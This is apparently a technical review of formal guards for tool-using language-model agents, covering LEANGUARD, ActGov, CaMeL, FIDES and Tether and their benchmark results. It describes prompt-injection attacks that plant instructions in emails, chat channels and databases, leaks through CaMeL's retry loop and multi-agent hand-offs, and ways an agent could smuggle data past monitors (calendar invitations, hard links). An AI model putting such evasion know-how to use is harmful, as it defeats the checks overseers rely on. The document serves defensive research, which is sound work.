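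D(c) = allow ⇔ (⋁ₚ p(c)) ∧ (⋀ᵣ r(c)) ∧ (⋀_f ¬f(c)) ∧ ErrorFree(c),

where p, r and f range over the permits, requirements and prohibitions that apply to the call. In words, at least one permit holds, every requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and no error occurs during the evaluation. A call without a permit is refused by default, and even a broad permit can't override an unmet requirement.

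The error condition handles missing data. Suppose a rule requires that an order has not already been refunded, but its refund status is missing from the database. A program that treated missing data as "false" would conclude that the order had not been refunded and allow the call. LEANGUARD treats the missing status as an error and refuses the call.

Rules about the past use three operators:

- PREVIOUS p: p was true at the preceding relevant event.
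- ONCE p: p was true at some earlier event.
- SINCE p q: q was true at some earlier event, and p has been true ever since.

For example, "not logged out SINCE logged in" means that the customer is still logged in. A rule can limit each operator to a time window, or to events that share a customer, conversation or resource. "The previous event" can then mean the previous event for this order, even if the agent has handled other orders in between.

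These operators can also close the loophole from the opening example, in which an agent could add card G to the customer's profile and then send the refund there. An engineer could add the requirement

ONCE (conversation starts ∧ card in profile),

limited to the current conversation. For this to work, the adapter must record the profile when the conversation starts, since a later snapshot would include the new card.

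### Applying the formula to a refund

LEANGUARD's policy for the retail tasks in τ²-bench has 17 rules for 16 tools, written in 97 lines of Lean. It contains one permit, a schema rule and a set of requirements, with no prohibitions. Suppose a logged-in customer wants to return a delivered tablet. The agent has read the order's status, and the customer has confirmed a refund to card G. The table shows how a simplified version of the policy handles the return call and two later attempts.

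| Condition | Refund to card G | Refund to original method, old confirmation | Refund to original method, new confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A permit covers the tool | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The arguments fit the schema | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The customer has logged in and owns the order | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The agent has read the order's status | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The order has been delivered | Yes | Yes | Yes |
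| The customer confirmed this exact call | Yes | **No** | Yes |
| The payment method follows the store's rule | **No** | Yes | Yes |
| No prohibition applies | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No error occurred | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Decision | Refuse | Refuse | Allow |

The second attempt fails because LEANGUARD ties each confirmation to the exact arguments, the resource and the state of the database. A confirmation for card G doesn't cover another payment method, so the agent has to ask again. Each confirmation also works only once, so the agent can't reuse it for a second refund.

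### What the theorem covers

Sankar and colleagues prove that for every policy and every context c, if LEANGUARD returns "allow", then c satisfies the admission formula as defined in LeanLTL, an independent Lean library for temporal logic. The verified plan validator had a similar theorem. LEANGUARD has to handle time windows, nested operators and missing data, which are easy to get wrong.

LeanLTL's operators work forwards in time, but the rules refer to past events, so the proof orders the journal from the newest event to the oldest. Moving forwards through the list then means going back in time, and ONCE becomes the standard operator "eventually", while SINCE becomes "until". The researchers first prove that the program evaluates single temporal formulas correctly, then extend the result to combinations of rules and finally to the complete decision with its error condition. Lean checks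 the proofs when an engineer builds the policy, so they don't delay tool calls.

The step from this theorem to the real store needs two premises:

- The adapter's facts faithfully reflect the database.
- Every consequential tool call passes through the gate.

If the observation mapping is faithful and mediation is complete, the agent cannot cause any change that the policy denies. LEANGUARD assumes both conditions without proving them.

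Confirmations are a weak point in the first premise. The theorem guarantees that if the policy requires a confirmation, an admitted call has an unused one on record, but it doesn't guarantee that the record matches what the customer said. In the τ²-bench experiments, a language model acted as the confirmation screen, and in one case the approval it produced left out the customer's payment limit. A real button would be more reliable, provided the screen shows the same details the tool receives.

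The second premise covers only tool calls. An agent can also do harm by misstating the refund policy to a customer, and no rule about tool calls will prevent that.

### Repairing a refused call

When LEANGUARD refuses a call, it can tell the agent which rule failed and leave the agent to fix it. Sankar and colleagues also had Lean search for a correction itself. Let x be the refused arguments and C a finite list of possible replacements. Lean looks for an x′ in C such that

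EditOK(x, x′) ∧ D(c(x′)) = allow,

where c(x′) is the same context with the new arguments. EditOK defines which changes preserve what the user wanted.

Suppose an account has a budget of 100 units and has already spent 60. The agent proposes to spend another 70, which would bring the total to 130. If the task allows a smaller amount, Lean can change 70 to 40 and prove that the policy admits the new call, since 60 + 40 is exactly 100. The search tries up to 32 candidates in order of preference and returns the first one for which it finds a proof.

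The researchers replayed 1,613 refusals from τ²-bench. In 252 of them, different argument values could have fixed the problem. The others needed a different tool, an earlier step or the customer's approval, or the agent should not have made the call at all. Lean found a proved repair for 88 of the 252, in a median time of 2 milliseconds. Of these repairs, 64 sent a refund to the order's original payment method, and 18 charged a flight change to a card instead of a travel certificate. Of the 252, 47 had no candidates to try.

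The researchers ran the search only after the conversations had ended, so they could not test whether the repairs would have helped. There is some indirect evidence that they might have. In 22 cases the agent later made the repaired call on its own, and 16 of those tasks succeeded, compared with 7 of the other 66. But agents that find the right correction may also be better at the rest of the task.

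A proved repair is a call that the store permits, but the customer may not want it. Someone who asked for a refund on card G might prefer to keep the tablet if the money can only go back to an old credit card. Whether the repair suits the customer depends on EditOK, which someone has to specify correctly. The search keeps the facts and the journal fixed while it changes the arguments, so a repaired call must go through the normal check before it runs, and the customer would have to confirm the new payment method.

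### Checking the rules themselves

LEANGUARD's theorem holds for every policy, so the program would correctly evaluate even a policy that permits every call and requires nothing. To find out whether a particular set of rules is any good, an engineer has to state a property the rules should have and prove that they have it.

Sankar and colleagues did this for one template, which they used on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. They proved that every call the template admits uses a tool with a reviewed contract and has a valid grant for each of its effects, and that any admitted call that needs approval also has an unused confirmation.

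Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ActGov*, use an SMT solver to check new rules before deployment. A language model drafts the rules from tool descriptions, examples of ordinary tasks and examples of attacks. They fall into three layers:

- Task permissions limit the agent to the tools and resources that the user's request needs.
- Hard invariants apply to every task. One of them blocks actions whose target comes from untrusted content.
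- Procedural obligations require something further, such as approval, when the situation is uncertain.

The rules refer to a fixed set of "records", each with a limited number of possible values. One record gives the origin of an argument, which might be the user's request, untrusted content or unknown. For each security assertion A, Z3 looks for record values r and a decision v that satisfy

Domain(r) ∧ Policy(r, v) ∧ ¬A(r, v).

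A solution describes a situation in which the rules lead to a decision that the assertion forbids. Suppose the assertion is that the agent never pays anyone whose details came from untrusted content. A draft rule might block new transfers to such payees but overlook changes to a scheduled transfer. Z3 could then return this counterexample:

- The agent is changing the payee of a scheduled transfer.
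- The task permits changes to scheduled transfers.
- The new payee comes from an untrusted email.
- The decision is "allow".

The language model revises the rules and Z3 checks them again. The same queries can expose conflicts between rules. The rules go into use only when none of the queries has a solution, and in the main experiments people also reviewed them.

This proof covers every combination of record values, but the values can be wrong. At run time, a language model fills in some records, including the origin of an argument. If it labels a payee from a malicious email as the user's own choice, the verified rules may allow the payment.

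Another problem is that a policy can satisfy every assertion of this kind by refusing every call. When Zhang and colleagues applied rules developed on one benchmark to a second, every attack failed, but the agent completed only 10% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 60% under rules developed for the second benchmark. The solver could also help here if engineers added assertions about calls that the rules must allow. Such a check would resemble the progress property that was missing for the steel-rolling programs.

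### What a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect set of rules can't make a gate enforce every policy. Fred Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits for monitors that watch a program's steps and stop it before it breaks a policy. Such a monitor has access to the steps so far and the one the program is about to take, but not to future steps or to other ways the program might have run. Schneider shows that a policy must therefore meet three conditions:

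- It must be possible to judge each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs.
- If a partial run breaks the policy, no later step can make up for it. The program might stop at that point, so the monitor can't wait for an improvement.
- Every violation must show up after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are called safety properties. They state that some bad thing never happens, such as "never send a message after reading a file". The monitor for this policy has two states. It starts in "no file read" and moves to "file read" when the program reads a file. From then on, it stops the program if the program tries to send anything. A tool-call gate could enforce the same rule with one bit of memory.

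A monitor of this kind cannot force a required action to happen. Schneider's example is a seller who should deliver a service once the customer has paid. The monitor can block everything except delivery, but the seller can still do nothing. However long the customer has waited, delivery could still be the next step, so the monitor never reaches a point where the policy is definitely broken. Similarly, a gate that can refuse a refund to card G can't make the agent issue a refund that the store owes.

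Suppose every approved refund must eventually be paid. The system in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) treats this rule as pending after an approval and can mark it as broken only when the session ends without a payment. That result is useful for evaluating recorded sessions, but it comes too late to help the customer.

An engineer can often replace such a rule with a related safety property. For example, the gate could block the agent from closing a case while an approved refund is unpaid. The agent could still leave the case open forever, so a person would have to look for stale cases. A deadline such as "pay within one hour" is also a safety property, because a violation is certain once the hour passes without payment, but the monitor can't keep the hour from passing. Separate software could issue overdue refunds automatically, but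 it would need its own checks.

### Permitted calls that add up to harm

Shields for robots have to account for future states, because a robot trapped in a hot cell overheats even if it does nothing. A tool-call gate usually doesn't need to, because refusing a call leaves the database unchanged.

This assumption can fail when two calls belong together. Suppose an agent cancels an order and then tries to refund the customer, but the refund needs a manager's approval and the gate refuses it. Both decisions follow the rules, yet the customer has neither the tablet nor the money. The store could prevent this by combining the two operations in one tool, or by requiring the approval before the cancellation.

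More often, the trouble is that no rule covers the total effect of several calls. Suppose a store limits each goodwill refund to $50 and has no rule about the total. An agent could issue 20 such refunds and give away $1,000. The admission formula is true for each of the 20 calls, so the theorem about the evaluator holds throughout. The journal contains everything needed to catch the problem, but only a rule that adds up past refunds would use it:

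(sum of earlier refunds) + (new refund) ≤ limit.

If the sum covers only the current conversation, the customer can get more refunds by starting another. Sankar and colleagues found a similar gap in their own formal policy, which had no rule for limits on the cumulative amount of mobile data an agent may add for a customer. They found it when reviewing conversations that a language model had flagged as breaking the benchmark's policy, some of which involved these limits.

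Attackers can exploit such gaps. Kekatos and colleagues describe a benchmark called STAC, in which each attack is a chain of calls that look harmless individually. An engineer can write a rule against a known chain, but a general rule may block too much. For example, "Never send a message after reading a file" would stop an agent from leaking a confidential report, but also from reading a public timetable and emailing the departure times to a colleague.

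The rule may also block too little. Schneider warns that there can be many ways to send a message, some hard to find, and that the definition of "send" has to include them all. An AI agent, for example, could send stolen text in a calendar invitation or a web address.

A more precise rule would depend on whether the message contains information from the confidential report. This is hard to check because it depends partly on what would have happened in other runs. If the agent sends "yes" after reading a report, the message reveals something only if a different report could have led to a different message. Schneider therefore concludes that no monitor of this kind can enforce exactly the policy "no information leaks". Such a monitor can only enforce a stricter rule that blocks some harmless messages along with all leaks.

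## Proofs about where an agent's data may flow

Suppose a coding agent may upload a status report to an outside website but must never send the company's server inventory there. Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, consider an agent that runs three commands:

1. Upload report.txt.
2. Copy servers.csv, the inventory, over report.txt.
3. Upload report.txt.

The first and third commands are identical, so a gate that receives only the call must allow both or refuse both, even though the first is harmless and the third discloses the inventory.

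A gate with a journal could refuse to upload any file into which an earlier command copied the inventory. But the agent might copy the inventory to tmp.csv and then copy tmp.csv over the report. Blocking that upload requires a second rule, and a chain of three copies requires a third. Sistla and colleagues calculate that in Dogwood, Amazon's language for rules about past events, if m different actions can copy a file, the rules for chains of up to k copies need m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns. These rules still miss any longer chain. A broader rule could block the upload of any file written after the agent read the inventory. This catches every chain, but it also blocks a harmless page copied from a public template after that read.

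Information flow control attaches a label to each file or value, and every copy inherits the label. A single rule, "upload only public files", then applies no matter how many times the data has been copied.

### Labels and how they combine

Labels are ordered, and ℓ₁ ⊑ ℓ₂ means that data with label ℓ₁ may flow to a place with label ℓ₂. The simplest order for secrecy is Public ⊑ Secret. For trust it is Trusted ⊑ Untrusted, because trusted data may flow to an untrusted place but not the reverse. When a program combines two inputs, the result gets their join, ℓ₁ ⊔ ℓ₂, which is the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both.

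*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) also describes labels that are sets of people. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, a text that draws on both may go only to Bob and Carol. The join of two reader sets is therefore their intersection. A trust label lists everyone who could have written the data, and the join of two trust labels is their union.

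Language models make labels hard to keep precise. In general no one can tell which parts of a prompt influenced the answer, so a cautious tracker gives the answer the join of all the labels in the prompt. After the model has read one web page, everything it writes counts as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes this as label explosion, where every piece of data ends up with every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

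### Why one run cannot reveal a leak

The usual definition of secrecy is noninterference. A program leaks nothing in this sense if an outside observer cannot tell apart any two runs that start with the same public data but different secrets. Because the definition compares runs, a monitor that follows only one run cannot check it directly.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, illustrate the problem with a classic trick from the 1970s. An attacker wants to know whether a bank balance is above some threshold. The variables "tmp" and "rich" both start out true and public, and the program has three lines:

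1. If the balance is above the threshold, set tmp to false.
2. If tmp is true, set rich to false.
3. If rich is true, email the attacker.

| Line | Balance above the threshold | Balance below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | tmp becomes false and secret | Nothing happens, so tmp stays true and public |
| 2 | Nothing happens, so rich stays true and public | rich becomes false and stays public |
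| 3 | The program sends the email | The program sends nothing |

A monitor that updates a variable's label only when the program assigns a value to it will find nothing wrong in either run, because the decision to send the email depends on a public variable. But the email arrives exactly when the balance is high. In the first run, "rich" reveals the secret because an assignment did not happen.

One remedy is to stop the program whenever it is about to change a public variable inside a branch that depends on a secret. The run with the high balance then ends at line 1. This also stops some harmless programs, such as one that never uses the variable again, and Schneider's argument about monitors implies that stopping some harmless programs is unavoidable. An observer may still learn something about the secret by noticing that the program stopped. Most theorems in this field do not rule out this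 small leak and are called "termination-insensitive".

### CaMeL writes the program before reading the data

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented CaMeL, a defence against prompt injection that combines labels with a strict division of work:

- A privileged language model receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never receives the output of a tool.
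- A quarantined language model reads untrusted text and extracts values from it. It cannot call tools.
- An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. It attaches "capabilities" to every value, which record where the value came from and who may read it.

*CaMeLoT* gives the example of an agent that has to find Bob's address in a chat channel and send him the message "Meeting at 3pm". The program reads the channel, uses the quarantined model to extract Bob's address, and sends the message. Someone may have planted an instruction in the channel to forward confidential files, but the program has no line that forwards files, and nothing in the channel can add one.

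The planted text could still cause the quarantined model to return the attacker's address as Bob's. To prevent this, CaMeL checks a security policy before each tool call. A policy could refuse any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source, but that would also block the task even when there is no attack, because Bob's real address comes from the same source.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's main guarantee as control-flow integrity. The agent can make only the sequences of tool calls that its program allows, and only trusted information shapes the program. Untrusted data can influence which existing branch the program takes but cannot create a new one.

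This guarantee is strong but rests on the architecture, not on a machine-checked proof. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter has the flaw in the table above. They also found a leak in the ordinary Python loop around the interpreter. The loop retries failed programs and does not track labels. An attacker can learn one bit about a secret from whether a policy blocked an attempt, and can collect more bits through the retries. With about 20 such yes-or-no answers, the attacker can find a balance between zero and a million dollars, to the dollar.

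### What CaMeL costs in completed tasks

CaMeL stops nearly all attacks in tests by other researchers, but completes far fewer tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of everyday tasks with planted instructions. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, and the agent completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. On newly written attacks, *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) measured a utility of 27.5% and an attack success rate of 2.5%, down from 17.5% without a defence.

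Part of the loss in task success comes from planning without seeing any data. The privileged model has to write the code that processes a tool's output before seeing that output, and it cannot add a step if the output turns out to require one. A request such as "do everything on my to-do list" is nearly impossible to plan this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this loss with all security policies switched off. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest.

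The policies also reduce task success. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL, GPT-5.2 succeeded in 32 of 48 attempts at banking tasks without policy checks and in 18 with them. Better models will probably reduce this problem less than the previous one, since even a capable model can't complete a task when a policy forbids the data flow the task needs.

Operating a computer through its screen requires much longer plans. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports an average of 41 tool calls and 40 branches per plan in its main design, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on AgentDojo.

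Writing the program first also lets a model checker examine it before any tool runs. *CaMeLoT* translates the program into a finite-state model and checks temporal rules on every path. If a rule fails, the privileged model receives the counterexample and repairs the program. The rules can include "every open ticket is eventually closed", which a run-time monitor cannot enforce.

### When one agent gives instructions to another

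CaMeL's guarantee covers a single agent, and Peters-Gill and colleagues show that it can fail when several protected agents work together. In their example, a user asks the agents to send Julie a Slack message summarizing job applications. One agent reads the database, a second coordinates, and a third sends messages. The database contains a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

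The first two agents correctly treat the text as untrusted data. But the coordinator puts the summary inside its request to the third agent, which treats the whole request as coming from its user. That agent's privileged model reads the planted instruction and adds an email to its program.

They prove that this weakness is general. Under a mild assumption about what users can ask for, any hierarchy of two or more such agents lacks control-flow integrity if at least one tool returns untrusted data. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and preserves the labels between agents. In their tests, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0% with multi-CaMeL.

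### FIDES hides values from the model

Microsoft's FIDES (Costa et al.) keeps the usual agent loop, in which the model chooses each call after receiving the result of the last one. The conversation has a label. When a tool returns data with a more restrictive label, FIDES stores the data in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents, so the conversation stays trusted.

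If the agent needs to know what the data contains, it can query a quarantined model, for example to check whether any of three emails contains a meeting request. The quarantined model may answer only yes or no. One bit is too little to hold an instruction, so a policy can let the agent act on the answer. The agent can also read the variable directly, but the conversation then becomes untrusted.

Two kinds of policy use these labels. One requires consequential calls to come from a trusted conversation, and the other allows data to go only to people permitted to read it. The table gives results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Task figures are the percentage completed with no attack present, and attack counts exclude cases that the benchmark misjudged.

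| System | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 0 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 | 21 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 0 |

On average across the four areas, policy checks cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%. By hiding values in variables, FIDES completed 50%. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's advantage over the ordinary agent with checks grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

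The zeros in the last column are partly due to the setup. Costa and colleagues labelled a data field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A real company has no list of attacks to work from, and an attack through a field wrongly labelled as trusted would pass the checks. Many tools also come without labels. For these, *APPA* (2026), a later system, tracks the sources whose labels are still unknown and admits only calls that would also have passed with the missing labels filled in.

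FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, which is weaker than noninterference. For any given sequence of steps, the data written to public places does not depend on secrets, but an observer may still learn something from which steps the agent takes. For example, if an agent emails a supplier only when an account is overdrawn, the email reveals the overdraft whatever its text. Costa and colleagues consider noninterference too restrictive because it would in effect ban the agent from writing anything public after reading a secret.

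### Which disclosures count as leaks

Useful agents often have to disclose private information. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sends its user's availability to anyone who asks for a meeting. This violates noninterference, though it is what the user wants.

Dongol therefore compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor, but whose language model never obeys untrusted text. The real agent is "relatively secure" if anything an attacker can learn from it, they could also learn from the reference agent. If a planted instruction makes the assistant send the calendar, the attacker learns nothing extra, because a genuine meeting request would have had the same result. But if the instruction makes the assistant add a password reset code, the agent fails the test.

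Dongol proves in Isabelle that a simple monitor is always enough if it withdraws every tool that a planted instruction could call, no later than when the agent first reads untrusted text, and never gives those tools back. The theorem covers every plan, but it assumes that each planted instruction triggers a single call and that the times when the model obeys are fixed in advance. The user also loses those tools for the rest of the task, and relative security does not measure this loss because the reference agent loses them too.

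The framework can also expose timing leaks. Suppose the user must approve the exact text of each message, and a planted instruction tells the agent to send a private value early. The monitor allows that call only if the value equals the approved text. The attacker receives the same message either way, but it arrives one step sooner if the two are equal. Dongol proves that this design is relatively secure against an attacker who knows only the content and order of messages, and that it is not relatively secure against one who can also time them.

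Garby and colleagues prove noninterference for a whole programming language in which every value has a label. The theorem covers programs that a language model writes during the run. Lean checks the proof, which is about the same interpreter that calls the language model. A programmer can declare an untrusted value trustworthy with an "endorse" command, and a second theorem shows that endorsing a value never makes a secret public.

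The Randori agent tests its program on simulated tools before it touches real data, so it can fix errors without picking up untrusted labels. With GPT-5.2, it succeeded in 36 of 48 attempts at the banking tasks, twice as many as CaMeL with policy checks, although Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies. Across three models, 2 of 1,296 attacked runs went wrong. The secrecy theorem does not rule out every attack, because the program may endorse a value that an attacker has chosen.

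### Running a command in a disposable copy

CaMeL and FIDES need to know in advance what each tool does. This is a problem for agents that use a command line, because a command such as "python job.py" could read any file and contact any server. Tether, which Sistla and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, finds out by running the command where it can do no lasting damage:

1. A component called Isolate runs the command on a disposable layer over the real file system. The command can read existing files, but its changes stay in the layer.
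2. Isolate records the command's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, write data or connect to a server. A local proxy holds back each outgoing network request.
3. Isolate translates these records into a sequence of abstract actions. There are 11 kinds, such as "read", "copy" and "uploadNet".
4. A monitor written in Lean checks each action against the policy and updates the labels. If it permits them all, Tether applies the file changes to the real system and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards them.

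The monitor's state is S = ⟨T, P, σ⟩. T is the label of everything the agent has read so far, P is its privilege level (ordinary user or administrator), and σ(r) is the label of the contents of file or server r. These are the transition rules that matter most here:

- read(r) changes T to T ⊔ σ(r).
- write(r) changes σ(r) to σ(r) ⊔ T.
- copy(a, b) changes σ(b) to σ(a) ⊔ loc(b), where loc(b) is a label for the folder that contains b.
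- uploadNet(a, host) changes nothing.

In the inventory example, servers.csv starts with the label Sensitive, and everything else is Public. The policy allows uploadNet(a, host) only if σ(a) ⊑ Public. The table first traces the version with an intermediate file, then the harmless page.

| Command | Inferred action | Decision | Effect on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | uploadNet(report.txt, website) | Allow, since Public ⊑ Public | None |
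| Copy the inventory | copy(servers.csv, tmp.csv) | Allow, since no rule forbids it | σ(tmp.csv) = Sensitive ⊔ Public = Sensitive |
| Copy the copy | copy(tmp.csv, report.txt) | Allow | σ(report.txt) = Sensitive |
| Upload the report | uploadNet(report.txt, website) | **Refuse**, since Sensitive ⋢ Public | None |
| Copy a public template | copy(template.txt, status.txt) | Allow | σ(status.txt) = Public |
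| Upload the new page | uploadNet(status.txt, website) | Allow | None |

T stays Public throughout because the agent moved the inventory without reading it. If the agent had displayed the file on its screen, the read rule would have raised T to Sensitive. A fuller version of the policy checks T ⊔ σ(a) before an upload, so after that read it would block even the upload of the harmless page.

Isolate also has to over-approximate. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Isolate treats the second file as containing data from the first, even if the script wrote something unrelated.

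### What Lean proves and what fuzzing tests

Some of Tether's theorems hold for every policy in its language. A permissive rule cannot override a refusal, for example, the order of the rules makes no difference, and a refused action leaves the labels unchanged. Sistla and colleagues also proved seven properties of the 24-rule policy from their experiments:

- Secret data never enters the agent's context, provided it was not there at the start.
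- An agent that has read sensitive, secret or untrusted data cannot gain administrator privileges.
- The agent cannot change protected system files, apart from listed exceptions.
- After reading sensitive, secret or untrusted data, it cannot change any protected file except caches.
- Secret data stays on local machines, and sensitive data reaches only those and the application's own services.
- Nothing goes to a blocked server.
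- If there is a list of approved servers, the agent contacts no others outside the local network and the application's services.

These properties hold for permitted sequences of abstract actions, however long. A language model writes the proofs by induction on the sequence, and Lean checks them. The fifth property tracks the data itself through the actions instead of relying on the labels, so its proof would fail if the copy rule didn't pass a label on.

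None of these theorems shows that Isolate infers the right actions from a real command. Linux has many ways to copy a file, and if Isolate misses one, the monitor will work from a label that is too low. Sistla and colleagues test this step by fuzzing, which means running many randomly generated cases. The fuzzer generates a network of file operations and works out the correct abstract actions. It then writes a shell script that performs each operation in a randomly chosen way, runs the script in Isolate, and compares the resulting decision and labels with the correct ones.

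They also had a Gemini model try to get around Tether on ten tasks. Together, the fuzzer and the model exposed several gaps, including one involving hard links, which give a file a second name. The model's success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions of Tether. These results are useful evidence about the observation mapping, but a method of copying that neither the fuzzer nor the model tried could still get past Tether.

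### Detection, false alarms and attacks out of scope

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded benign and adversarial runs from coding-agent benchmarks. They compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews each command, and also tried Auto Mode with Tether's policy in its instructions.

| Monitor | Adversarial runs stopped | Benign runs stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
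| Auto Mode | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

In 50 of Tether's 74 false alarms, the agent had edited a protected file when the task did not ask for it, and in 7 it had contacted an undeclared server. Sistla and colleagues regard these 57 refusals as justified. The other 17 came from commands such as a search through every file on the machine, which opened secret files along the way.

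The false-alarm rate may be higher outside these benchmarks, because the researchers refined the policy using runs from them. Attacks are also much rarer in practice than in these tests. If one run in 1,000 were an attack, a monitor with Tether's rates would stop about 47 benign runs for each adversarial one.

These figures cover only runs in which Tether could trace every action. It does not yet model what happens inside databases or in background processes that outlive a command. A stricter policy can forbid both, but would also block legitimate uses. Encrypted web traffic is another gap, since the prototype can decrypt it only for the simulated servers in the tests. The trusted computing base includes the Linux kernel, the tracing software, the proxy, Isolate, and Lean's compiler and runtime.

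Some attacks do not involve a forbidden flow. Among the replayable runs outside Tether's scope, 28.2% in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other could be judged only by reading what the agent wrote. For example, an agent with permission to edit a login page could add a back door to it, and Tether would commit the change because all the labels would be correct.

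## Benchmark experiments on tool-call checks

Researchers use benchmarks, mainly τ²-bench, AgentDojo and DTap, to estimate how often agents propose forbidden calls and whether they can still finish their work once a gate refuses some of those calls. Neither can be determined from a proof about the gate.

### Three benchmarks

τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark behind the refund example, uses a language model to play the customer. It has 115 retail, 50 airline and 114 telecom tasks. The retail database holds 500 customers and 1,000 orders, and seven of the agent's tools can change it. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer also has tools, such as one for turning off airplane mode on a phone, and the agent has to talk the customer through using them.

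A program scores each task mainly by checking the final state of the database, so breaking a rule lowers the score only if it changes the outcome. An agent that issues the right refund without asking for confirmation can still get full marks. The simulated customers also make mistakes. The benchmark's developers measured error rates of 40% in the original retail tasks (12% critical) and 16% in telecom (6% critical).

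Results vary from run to run, so researchers often report pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. If it succeeds in c of n attempts, the estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The final figure is the average over all tasks. With four successes in five attempts, pass^1 is 4/5 and pass^2 is 6/10.

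*AgentDojo* (2024) tests resistance to prompt injection. It has 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, travel and Slack, and originally combined them with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could put it, such as in the body of an email. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that fixed programs then inspect the simulated accounts, for example to see whether money has moved, so no language model has to judge the result. AgentDojo's developers call its attacks relatively simple.

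In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) call AgentDojo static and unrealistic. Their alternative simulates more than 50 services, such as Gmail and PayPal, in 14 domains. Of its 6,682 tasks, 3,876 are attacks. Some are direct, meaning that the user asks for something harmful. In the indirect ones, someone else has planted instructions in the data or tools that an honest user's agent uses. An automated attacker refined the attacks against a stand-in agent, and people reviewed them. Each attack comes with a judge that inspects the resulting state of the services.

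These attacks work on well-known agent products. Indirect attacks succeeded 55.7% of the time against agents built with Google's ADK. Attacks succeeded about 25% of the time even against Claude Code, the most resistant agent in the comparison.

### LEANGUARD on customer-service tasks

Sankar and colleagues tested LEANGUARD with five Qwen models of 0.8 to 27 billion parameters on 278 τ²-bench tasks. Each model attempted every task once without a gate, once with a gate that refused forbidden calls, and once with a gate that also named the broken rule and gave a hint.

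Without the gate, the agents carried out at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 conversations, but with the gate they carried out none. The true number without the gate is probably higher, because the researchers could not check afterwards whether the customer had confirmed each change. Missing confirmations accounted for 338 of the 1,702 calls that LEANGUARD stopped.

Many of the other stopped calls would have done no damage. Of these, 534 were to tools outside the agent's own interface, nearly always tools on the customer's phone. Such calls never took effect in the runs without a gate either, so the number of refusals is a poor measure of harm prevented.

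Bare refusals lowered task success from 72.7% to 68.9%, a statistically significant loss. With feedback, it fell to 70.9%, a drop that could be chance (p = 0.21). Feedback also led the agents to make fewer blocked calls (719 instead of 983). They supplied what was missing and then completed the refused action in 48 cases instead of 34, though that is only 9.1% of the refused actions.

The average does not show that success in retail fell from 73.9% to 66.0% with feedback, while the other two domains improved slightly. Retail success also fell, by 11.9 percentage points, when the researchers ran one of the models four times on each task in the official test set. Part of the loss may come from a LEANGUARD rule that is stricter than the store's policy. The rule lets the agent modify each order only once, and it stopped 158 calls.

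### Why a read-only agent failed most DTap tasks

Sankar and colleagues also ran the five models with feedback on seven DTap domains. LEANGUARD cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9% and of indirect attacks from 22.3% to 3.8%. But benign utility, the share of ordinary tasks completed, fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

The main reason is the agents' permissions. The DTap policy admits a call only if a grant covers each of its effects, and in this experiment the agents had grants only to read public data and the customer's own records, so they could look up a flight but could not book one. The table shows success rates without and with the gate.

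| Domain | Ordinary tasks | Direct attacks | Indirect attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% | 13.0% → 1.2% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% | 20.9% → 10.8% |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% | 19.8% → 9.7% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% | 27.6% → 0.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% → 0.0% | 55.0% → 0.0% | 4.6% → 0.0% |
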